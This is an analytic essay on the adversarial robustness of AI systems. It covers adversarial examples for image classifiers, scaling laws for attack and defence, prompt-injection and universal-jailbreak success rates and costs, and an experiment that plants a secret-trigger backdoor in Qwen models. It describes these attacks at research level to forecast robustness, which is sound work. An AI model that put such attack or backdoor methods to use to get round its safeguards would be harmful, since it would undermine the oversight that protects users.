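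A program can also produce new questions that no model has seen, by changing a problem in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions without pawns, before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. The rotation doesn't change the value of such a position. Yet each model's two evaluations were within the value of three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal. A short script can generate any number of these positions, though few people need a language model to judge them.

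Testing a model on randomly chosen questions can also hide weaknesses that an opponent could find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained small models to continue chess games and counted how often an opponent could get them to make an illegal move. Training on 20 times as many games cut the success rate of an opponent playing random moves from 95% to 67%, but an opponent that chose each move to provoke an error still succeeded 97% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

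### Deliberate manipulation

Deliberate manipulation of deployed models seems to succeed less often against newer generations when the number of attempts is fixed. For example, prompt injection success rates have fallen across successive Claude models, although the tests may not be directly comparable. Persistent attackers still succeed much more often. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on its targets, succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

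The individual questions that Marcus and Davis made famous no longer trip language models. GPT-4 answered all 15, and informal rewordings didn't bring the failures back. Winograd schemas no longer expose language models either, although passing them didn't demonstrate common sense. Families of questions could still trip the models of late 2025, because a simple program could produce new chess questions that all six models failed. Deployed language models have become harder for adaptive attackers to exploit. Most attacks now need more attempts, but a well-prepared attacker can still succeed.

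## Does greater scale make AI systems robust?

The language models that answered the old trick questions correctly were mostly larger than the ones that failed them, so scale may explain part of the improvement. To test this, researchers vary the size of a model, its training data or its computing power, and measure how often an automated attack succeeds. They have done this longest with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture.

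### Small changes to an image

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8.

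A toy classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it rescales the 3,072 numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by +1 or −1, adds them up and chooses a class according to the total. Changing every number by 8/255, or about 0.031, moves the total by

3,072 × 0.031 ≈ 96

if all the changes push in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only √3,072 × 0.031 ≈ 1.7. An attacker who knows which way to push therefore does about 55 times as much damage as random noise. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they also combine many weak cues, so they can cope well with noise and still fail against a deliberate search.

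The standard defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues formulated in 2017 as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a permitted change to the image, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier f's answer gets worse. The inner step searches for the most damaging change to each training image. The outer step adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to do well despite that change. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step search, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

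The search only approximates the maximum, so a classifier can do well against the attack used in training and still fail against a better one, as Go programs did.

### Defences that failed and defences that lasted

Other researchers proposed defences that needed less computation, such as cleaning up an image before classifying it. Anish Athalye and colleagues broke a series of these in 2018. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reported that accuracy fell to 0% when several were retested with a stronger attack than their inventors had used. Some of the defences had only made it harder for a particular search method to find damaging changes.

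Testing then improved, but defences still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. Better adaptive attacks got around all thirteen. They point out that anyone can build a defence that stops one given attack without being robust, so they regard tests against earlier attacks as only a sanity check.

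RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks. Four of the defences it lists, all from 2019 or 2020, get less than 2% of the altered images right. The table shows how the CIFAR-10 record has changed, scoring each classifier by its lowest accuracy under any known attack. In years without a row, no entry beat the record.

| Year | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
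|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' classifier. A classifier with no adversarial training scores 94.8% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences, said in 2024 that his field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The table shows somewhat more progress than that, but most of it came early. The record rose by 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by 8 in the next four years, and the 2024 record was still the highest in April 2026.

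MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies the record-holding classifier after training, appeared to improve on it, scoring 75.3% against AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the modification cut the score to 73.1%, slightly below that of the unmodified classifier. The July 2026 survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.3% as the score of the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

### What more computing power would buy

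Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record while studying how robustness depends on scale. They trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the results with a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial images.

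The formula shows how to divide compute between model size and data. With good images, the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.48 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.52, so 100 times the compute is best used on a model about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large. Earlier record-holders had used models that were too large and datasets that were too small. By correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about a percentage point with the same training compute and a model less than a third of the size. They reached 73.7% by also using more compute.

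Further scaling looks far less promising. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used to set the record, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. The exact figure is unreliable because the estimate extends the fitted curve far beyond the data and assumes that training methods stay the same. But it would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for scaling alone to be practical.

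The 90% ceiling is partly due to flaws in the test itself. Under attack, the record-holding classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Three members of the research team tried to classify those 2,629 altered images and got about 64% right on average. If they also got right every image that the classifier did, their accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

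Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer showed the original object clearly or appeared to show a different one. Without those images, the classifier scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%. The human score comes from only three researchers, and the attack targeted the classifier rather than them, but a 17-point gap remains on images that people can mostly still recognise.

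Scale has also helped on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A 2024 project trained a classifier with about a billion parameters on roughly 5 billion examples and reached 71% accuracy under attack, more than ten points above earlier work. The permitted changes were half as large as in the CIFAR-10 test, so the two scores aren't comparable. In both cases the gains came from scaling up adversarial training, not just from getting better at ordinary images.

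### Model size in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of how size affects robustness in language models. It covers ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate. Adam Gleave, a co-author, had argued earlier that systems would stay exploitable without dedicated work on robustness.

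Six tasks asked a model to choose between two answers, such as judging whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful, whether two passwords matched, or which of two words was longer. Even the smallest models did well on most of these before an attack. Howe and colleagues then ran automated searches for inputs that cause errors, and counted only the items a model had originally got right. A seventh task tested whether Qwen models would still refuse harmful requests.

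Greater size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference to robustness. On the refusal task, larger models were consistently more robust, but they had already been through safety training, and their size may have helped them learn from it.

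Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, a program that scores other models' answers during their training. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with 1 billion or 8 billion, and one kind of attack worked better as the models grew. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies that also disagree. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. In another, size made no difference within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion.

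The attacker's compute had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success, meaning the success rate ρ divided by the failure rate, roughly follow a power law in the compute κ that the attacker spends:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = C × κ^a.

If *a* were 0.5, an attacker with a 1% success rate who used 100 times the resources would multiply the odds by 10 and succeed about 9% of the time. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave noted that a larger model tends to start from a lower success rate and to have a smaller *a*, so the attacker needs more resources for each further gain. The pattern held for most of the combinations the team tested.

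### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they searched for 200 new inputs that fooled the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Longer training brought it below 5% for models of every size.

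Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But running and training a larger model takes more compute per round, and the larger models needed more compute overall.

Canale reanalysed the published data and found that, on the spam task, the compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much defence compute, while its original training would have taken ten times as much compute. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

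The exponent may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smaller models for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more gradually, which probably increased the training compute for those models. When Canale used only the four smallest sizes, which shared one training schedule, the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the exponent is too low. The result also depends on training against a strong attack. After training against a weaker one, no model reached the 10% target against the strong attack.

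The protection carried over to some unfamiliar attacks. Against a search that altered a slightly different part of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the search altered a very different part, no model was reliably protected. Greater size therefore seems to let one repair cover more variants of an attack, at least those close to the original.

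Canale's experiments with Qwen2.5 models suggest that knowing a model's weakness can matter more than the model's size. He planted a behaviour that a secret trigger set off, then gave the models safety training. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes. The behaviour was in a part of the model that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent.

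### The attack-defence slope

A defence can keep improving and still fall behind if attackers gain more than defenders from each increase in compute. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on a single input, and how that amount grows with the compute used for adversarial training. The relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where a slope of 1 means that doubling the compute used for adversarial training also doubles the compute the attacker needs.

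Every slope they measured was below 1. To see what that implies, take a slope of 0.5 and write A for the attack compute needed and D for the defence compute:

A = c × D^0.5.

If the defender doubles its defence compute, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep the same success rate. Doubling the compute the attacker needs takes four times the defence compute, and raising it tenfold takes a hundred times. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has more than it needs to keep the old success rate, so the success rate rises.

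The defence can still be useful when the slope is low. In one test on the spam task, Howe and colleagues gave the models adversarial training that used 0.001% of their original training compute. An attacker who used a tenth of that amount on one input succeeded about half the time before the adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The defender also needs to train only once, while the attacker needs more compute for each new input.

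Larger models might eventually reverse the advantage because the constant c increases with model size. For the same defence compute, a larger model costs more to attack, so its whole line on the graph lies higher. If c keeps rising as models grow, attacking a single input could in the end cost more than the whole defence. In the example above, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost is

A/D = c/√D.

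A developer who spends 100 times as much on defending a larger model therefore needs c to rise more than tenfold to keep the attacker's relative position from improving.

No model in the study had reached the point where attack took more compute than defence. The prediction extends a trend among models of up to 12 billion parameters, tested mostly on simple classification tasks and with one method of defence. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Part of the rise in c may come from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, since every search has to query its target many times. Qwen models of different sizes took similar numbers of search steps to fool, so the larger ones took more compute to attack mainly because each step used more.

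Better methods could also change the slope. Howe and colleagues note that their search produced training examples inefficiently, and that developers can combine adversarial training with filters and other defences. Attackers can improve their methods too, and the study compared only a few existing ones.

### More time to reason

Developers can also use more compute while a model is answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason step by step before they answer. The team gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks and let them reason for longer.

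In one set of tests, models had to solve arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. In another, a model looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In a few settings the success rate rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

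These tasks all had a clear right answer. Longer reasoning helped less with requests for harmful information, where even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it wasn't clearly a violation, and longer reasoning didn't reliably make this harder, because a model can only apply a rule carefully if the rule settles the case.

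Two later papers narrow the result further. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When it was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example from adversarial training (training on attacked data). Differences in model size didn't explain the results. Longer reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it. Similarly, extra search made the ring attack on KataGo less successful but didn't stop it.

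### Why robustness might lag behind ability

Several theoretical results suggest that robustness should take more resources than ordinary accuracy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes a 2018 result about data, in which the task is to separate two overlapping clouds of points. If an attacker can shift every coordinate slightly, learning to separate them robustly can take about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which makes √d about 55.

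Artificial data may overcome a shortage of that size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the record-holding classifier also trained on 300 million artificial ones, 6,000 times as many. The artificial images helped, but the classifier still fails on a quarter of the test. Photographs are much more complicated than two clouds of points, so the factor of 55 shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is for real images.

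Model size may be another bottleneck. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by how sharply a model's output can change. If its Lipschitz constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r, so a small L means that small changes to an input have small effects. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their argument has three steps:

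1. In many dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all typical inputs. The chance that it matches n noisy labels is therefore tiny, at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p adjustable parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions.
3. For at least one of them to match all the labels, e^p must be large enough to offset the tiny chance in step 1, so p must be at least nd/L².

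Rearranging gives

L ≥ √(nd/p).

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n labels, but L, the limit on how sharply its output can change with its input, may then be as large as √d, where d is the number of values in each input. Fitting the labels smoothly, with L near 1, takes about n × d parameters. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit takes about 154 million parameters, compared with about 50,000 for a fit of any kind. On this account, models become large enough to be accurate long before they are large enough to be robust.

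The law applies only if the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise warrants. Step 1 also relies on isoperimetry, which makes the outputs of a smooth function cluster around their average. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why the proof needs it. Real photographs may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the number of parameters required. For the 300 million artificial images, the formula gives nearly a trillion parameters, but a model that sees most images only once does not need to fit every label so closely. The law is therefore a poor guide to how large a robust model has to be. It also gives only a minimum size, and a model that meets it can still fail.

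Another reason is that making a classifier robust tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs, perhaps because it has to give up cues that are useful but easy for an attacker to alter. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 93.7% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5%, so the robust ones made about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same design, in the cases where Bunzel could match them.

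The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy isn't fixed, though. Successive CIFAR-10 record-holders improved on both altered and unaltered images between 2018 and 2024. Howe and colleagues' language models mostly kept or improved their ordinary accuracy during adversarial training, and longer reasoning also makes models better at ordinary tasks. The trade-off may be severe only for some tasks and methods.

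Zaremba and colleagues point out that adversarial training faces another obstacle because it needs a defined set of changes to train against. For images, the rules of the CIFAR-10 test provide one by limiting how much an attacker can change each pixel value. Language model developers have no equivalent, so they train against known attacks, and attackers find new ones.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If models mainly lack data or parameters, robustness should arrive later than ability but still arrive as models grow. If the main problem is unforeseen attacks, scale will help only as far as larger models generalise from the attacks they were trained on. Howe and colleagues' results partly support both explanations: larger models resisted a slightly different attack better, but no size reliably resisted a very different one. The CIFAR-10 results show that progress can be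 slow even when researchers know exactly which changes the attacker may make.

Image classifiers are still *open* to attack. AutoAttack, a standard program that needs no tuning, turns about 21% of the best defended CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers into wrong ones. It succeeds every time against an ordinary classifier, so adversarial training has made it much harder to get one particular picture misclassified. But an attacker who can choose among pictures needs to try only about five on average to find one that works.

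## How can the path from exploitable to robust be forecast?

Forecasters can predict robustness by extending a fitted curve, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for image classifiers. They can also tally how past cases ended, track the resources needed to attack successive systems, or look at how reliably a system does ordinary work. These methods go wrong for different reasons, so it helps to use more than one.

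### Past cases as a base rate

The table lists thirteen cases. For those where the exploit was closed or became harder to carry out, the years run from the first known exploit to the result that settled the outcome. For the others, they run to the last known attack or search.

| Case | First known exploit | Settled or last searched | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1990 | 2007 | 17 | closed |
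| Limit hold'em | 2011 | 2014 | 3 | closed |
| Chess | 1978 | 2014 | 36 | costlier |
| Language models, deliberate attacks | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | costlier |
| Image classifiers | 2013 | 2026 | 13 | open |
| Finished machine-written text | 2019 | 2026 | 7 | open |
| Language models, trick questions | 2020 | 2025 | 5 | open |
| Simulated robots | 2019 | 2019 | under 1 | open |
| Arimaa | 2004 | 2015 | 11 | untested |
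| Go | 2022 | 2024 | 2 | untested |
| Dota 2 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | untested |
| No-limit hold'em | 2016 | 2017 | 1 | untested |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | 2019 | under 1 | untested |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. People's method of beating chess engines stopped working sometime between 2008 and 2014, and the table uses 2014. The row for deliberate attacks describes the best-defended language models, because others are still easy to break.

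Nine of the thirteen cases have no recorded end. Image classifiers have stayed exploitable for at least 13 years, and nobody knows how long they will remain so. For Dota 2, the record stops after two years because OpenAI retired the program. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out would make robustness seem to arrive quickly, because two of the four cases that ended (50%) did so within three years. Treating them as permanently exploitable would make it seem slow, because the share that ended within three years would fall to two of thirteen (15%).

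The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each censored case for as long as somebody was watching it. It is standard in medicine, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents, treating those that had not ended an episode by step 20 as censored. The estimated share of cases still exploitable after t years is

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i/n_i),

where the product runs over every time up to t at which some case ended, d_i is the number of cases that ended then, and n_i is the number still under observation just before.

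Eight of the cases lasted or were watched for at least three years, and two of them ended at year three, so the estimated share lasting beyond three years is S(3) = 6/8 = 75%. Checkers ended next, at year 17, when only it and chess were left, which halves the estimate to 37.5%. The estimate falls to zero at year 36, when chess ended. By this estimate, a quarter of exploitable systems have their exploit closed or made harder to use within three years (95% interval 7% to 69%), and the median time is 17 years. The estimates after year 13 depend only on checkers and chess.

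A simpler calculation gives a more usable rate. The cases in the table total 100 years, counting the two shortest as zero, and four of them ended. That is 4% a year, or a 1 − e^(−0.4) = 33% chance of ending within ten years. Counting only the closed cases lowers the rate to 2% a year and the ten-year chance to 18%.

Both calculations assume that the cases people stopped watching would have developed like the rest. This is doubtful, because developers tend to retire a program after a success. Such a program may have been closer to robust than average, or its developers may have retired it just before somebody found the next exploit.

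The share of cases that ended within three years depends on what counts as one case. Merging the two language-model rows into a single open case lowers the share from 25% to 14%. Splitting the trick questions into three cases instead (the GPT-2 failures, the GPT-3 failures and the Winograd schemas) raises it to 50%, because each lasted about three years. The choice of starting date also matters. Researchers first measured limit hold'em programs exactly in 2011, but the oldest program they measured dated from 2007. Counting from 2007 would make that case seven years long instead of three.

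The table also includes only well-known cases. Developers who repair a fault within months rarely publish its history. Adding five such systems, each repaired after a year, would raise the three-year share to 48%. Adding five obscure systems that stayed exploitable for a decade would lower it to 15%. Games are also overrepresented, and they supplied three of the four endings. Someone forecasting the security of an email agent should give more weight to the image classifiers and language models, but the table has very few of those.

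### The trend in attack cost

A second method tracks how much an attacker must spend to succeed once against each new system. If each try costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. The forecaster measures this cost for several generations of systems, using the best attack available against each, then plots it on a logarithmic scale and extends the line.

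In Go, the compute needed to train a winning attacker is more informative than the success rate of an old attack. The original ring attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo's June 2022 network and none against the May 2023 network, which would have suggested that the problem was solved within a year. But it was still possible to train a winning attacker against the May 2024 network. Doing so took 3,671 GPU-days, up from 2,223 for the 2022 network, an increase of about 30% a year. At that pace, an attack would take ten times the 2022 compute in 2031.

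That forecast depends on two data points, and the later attacker won a smaller share of its games. It also assumes an attacker who starts from nothing. Someone who already had the 2023 attacker needed only about 290 more GPU-days, so the compute required had hardly risen for an attacker who can download earlier work. And if the price of a GPU-day falls by more than about 23% a year, an attack that needs 30% more GPU-days each year gets cheaper in dollars.

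For language models, the clearest measurement of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long it took to find a universal jailbreak in two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biology. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly a fortyfold increase.

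Extending that line for another year would put the time needed to break a system above 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. There is little reason to believe this, because the expert applied an already public weakness in the first test but had to invent a new attack in the second. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes until the developer fixed the weakness. The comparison also covers one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI, which broke every system it tested, found much less progress on others.

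Differences between developers can be larger than the change over time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a comparison of four models that FAR.AI published in July 2026. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost of finding one above $14,200 for each. These two figures are censored, like the open cases, because the search stopped before it succeeded. A trend line that treated $14,200 as the actual cost would be wrong by an unknown amount.

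How hard a system is to break also depends on the attacker's skill. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had helped to compose. Of the random attacks, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks against Grok and 1.8% against Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% of the expert ones. Even if all 500 expert attacks had failed, that would only have ruled out success rates above about 0.6% for attacks of that kind. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's documentation in reporting that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 before its release, some within hours. OpenAI then blocked the attacks that AISI had reported.

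This method most often fails when the forecaster holds the attacker fixed while real attackers improve. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to withstand every model released in 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra later broke in on all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. The target was an ordinary computer network, not an AI system, but its defences were the same for both models. A forecaster therefore needs to measure each point on a cost trend with the best attacker available at the time.

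### Scaling curves for attack and defence

Forecasters can try to allow for better attackers by extrapolating attack and defence together. Howe and colleagues found that the attack compute needed, A, is related to defence compute, D, by A = c × D^s, where s is the attack-defence slope and c rises with model size. If c and D grow each year by factors of g_c and g_D, the attack compute needed grows by a factor of g_c × (g_D)^s. Robustness improves if this factor is larger than the annual growth factor of the compute available to attackers.

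Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence compute grows fourfold a year, c grows by 50% a year, and the slope is 0.5. The compute needed for an attack then grows by a factor of 1.5 × 4^0.5 = 3 a year. If attackers' budgets double each year, the needed compute grows by a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5 a year relative to those budgets. At that rate, attacks would need 100 times more compute, relative to budgets, after ln 100 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11 years. If the slope is 0.3, the yearly factor is only 1.14 and the same improvement takes 36 years. If attackers' budgets grow fourfold a year, the defender never achieves that improvement at either slope.

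A small error in the slope therefore changes the forecast by decades, and Howe and colleagues measured slopes only on models of up to 12 billion parameters, mostly doing simple classification. Such a forecast should include that range.

Theory also gives a reason to expect such curves to bend. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their finding for cybersecurity, which is that further increases tend to help the attacker when total investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

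A small model shows how this can happen. Let a program have ten flaws, and let each side find any given flaw with the same probability f, which rises with investment. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker with probability f(1 − f). The attacker has at least one useful flaw with probability

1 − (1 − f(1 − f))^10.

This is about 10% when f is 0.01, 61% when f is 0.1 and 94% when f is 0.5. It then falls to 61% when f is 0.9 and 10% when f is 0.99. Someone who measured only the first half of the curve would conclude that spending always favours the attacker.

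AI systems will reach the second half of this path only if their flaws run out. In the model, a system has ten flaws, and each repair permanently removes one. But variants of the ring attack still worked after KataGo was repaired, and if the supply of variants is practically unlimited, f never gets close to 1. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that defenders gain the advantage only if companies spend the money on defense.

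Other technologies may never come to favour the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. It also suggests that a very capable protein-prediction program might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker program had designed.

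### Reliability on ordinary tasks

Forecasters may be tempted to use data on reliability because data on attacks are scarcer. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures how long a task can be before AI agents start to fail at it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on software tasks, runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. Both horizons refer to the time human experts take, not the time the agent works.

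Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how the two are related. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is then

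h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For p = 0.8 this is 0.322 × h, and for p = 0.99 it is about 0.014 × h. The model would hold if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

The table compares it with the latest horizons, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
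|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 h |

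All six measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Most of the gaps are within the margin of error, and the models faced the same tasks, so their errors may be related. But the direction agrees with a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which changed Ord's mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than late. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the model and multiplies the 50% horizon by

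(ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's original formula, which assumes a constant failure rate. With k = 0.6, roughly Hamilton's estimate for AI agents, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is close to the measured ratios. The two versions differ widely at high reliability. Claude Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with k = 1 and 37 seconds with k = 0.6.

This difference also affects forecasts. In METR's current fit, horizons double about every 129 days. If that continued, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours about 2.2 years after Opus 4.6's release, in spring 2028, assuming a constant failure rate, but would take 3.6 years with the Weibull curve. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish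 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The measurements are also reaching their limit. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. When METR (2026) introduced the current set, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. A METR researcher quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) said that the description of the measurements as "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

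Even a perfect measurement would be a poor guide to how an agent performs against an adversary. A 50% success rate might mean that an agent succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others. An opponent who can choose the task gains no advantage against the first agent, but can beat the second every time by choosing a task it always fails. Real agents are somewhere in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

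Repeating a task can distinguish the two kinds of agent, because the chance that two runs both succeed is 25% for the first and 50% for the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses this to question the conclusion that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same decline, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if every run had been independent. Tasks therefore differ substantially in ways that their length doesn't capture, and an attacker would look for the ones the agent tends to fail.

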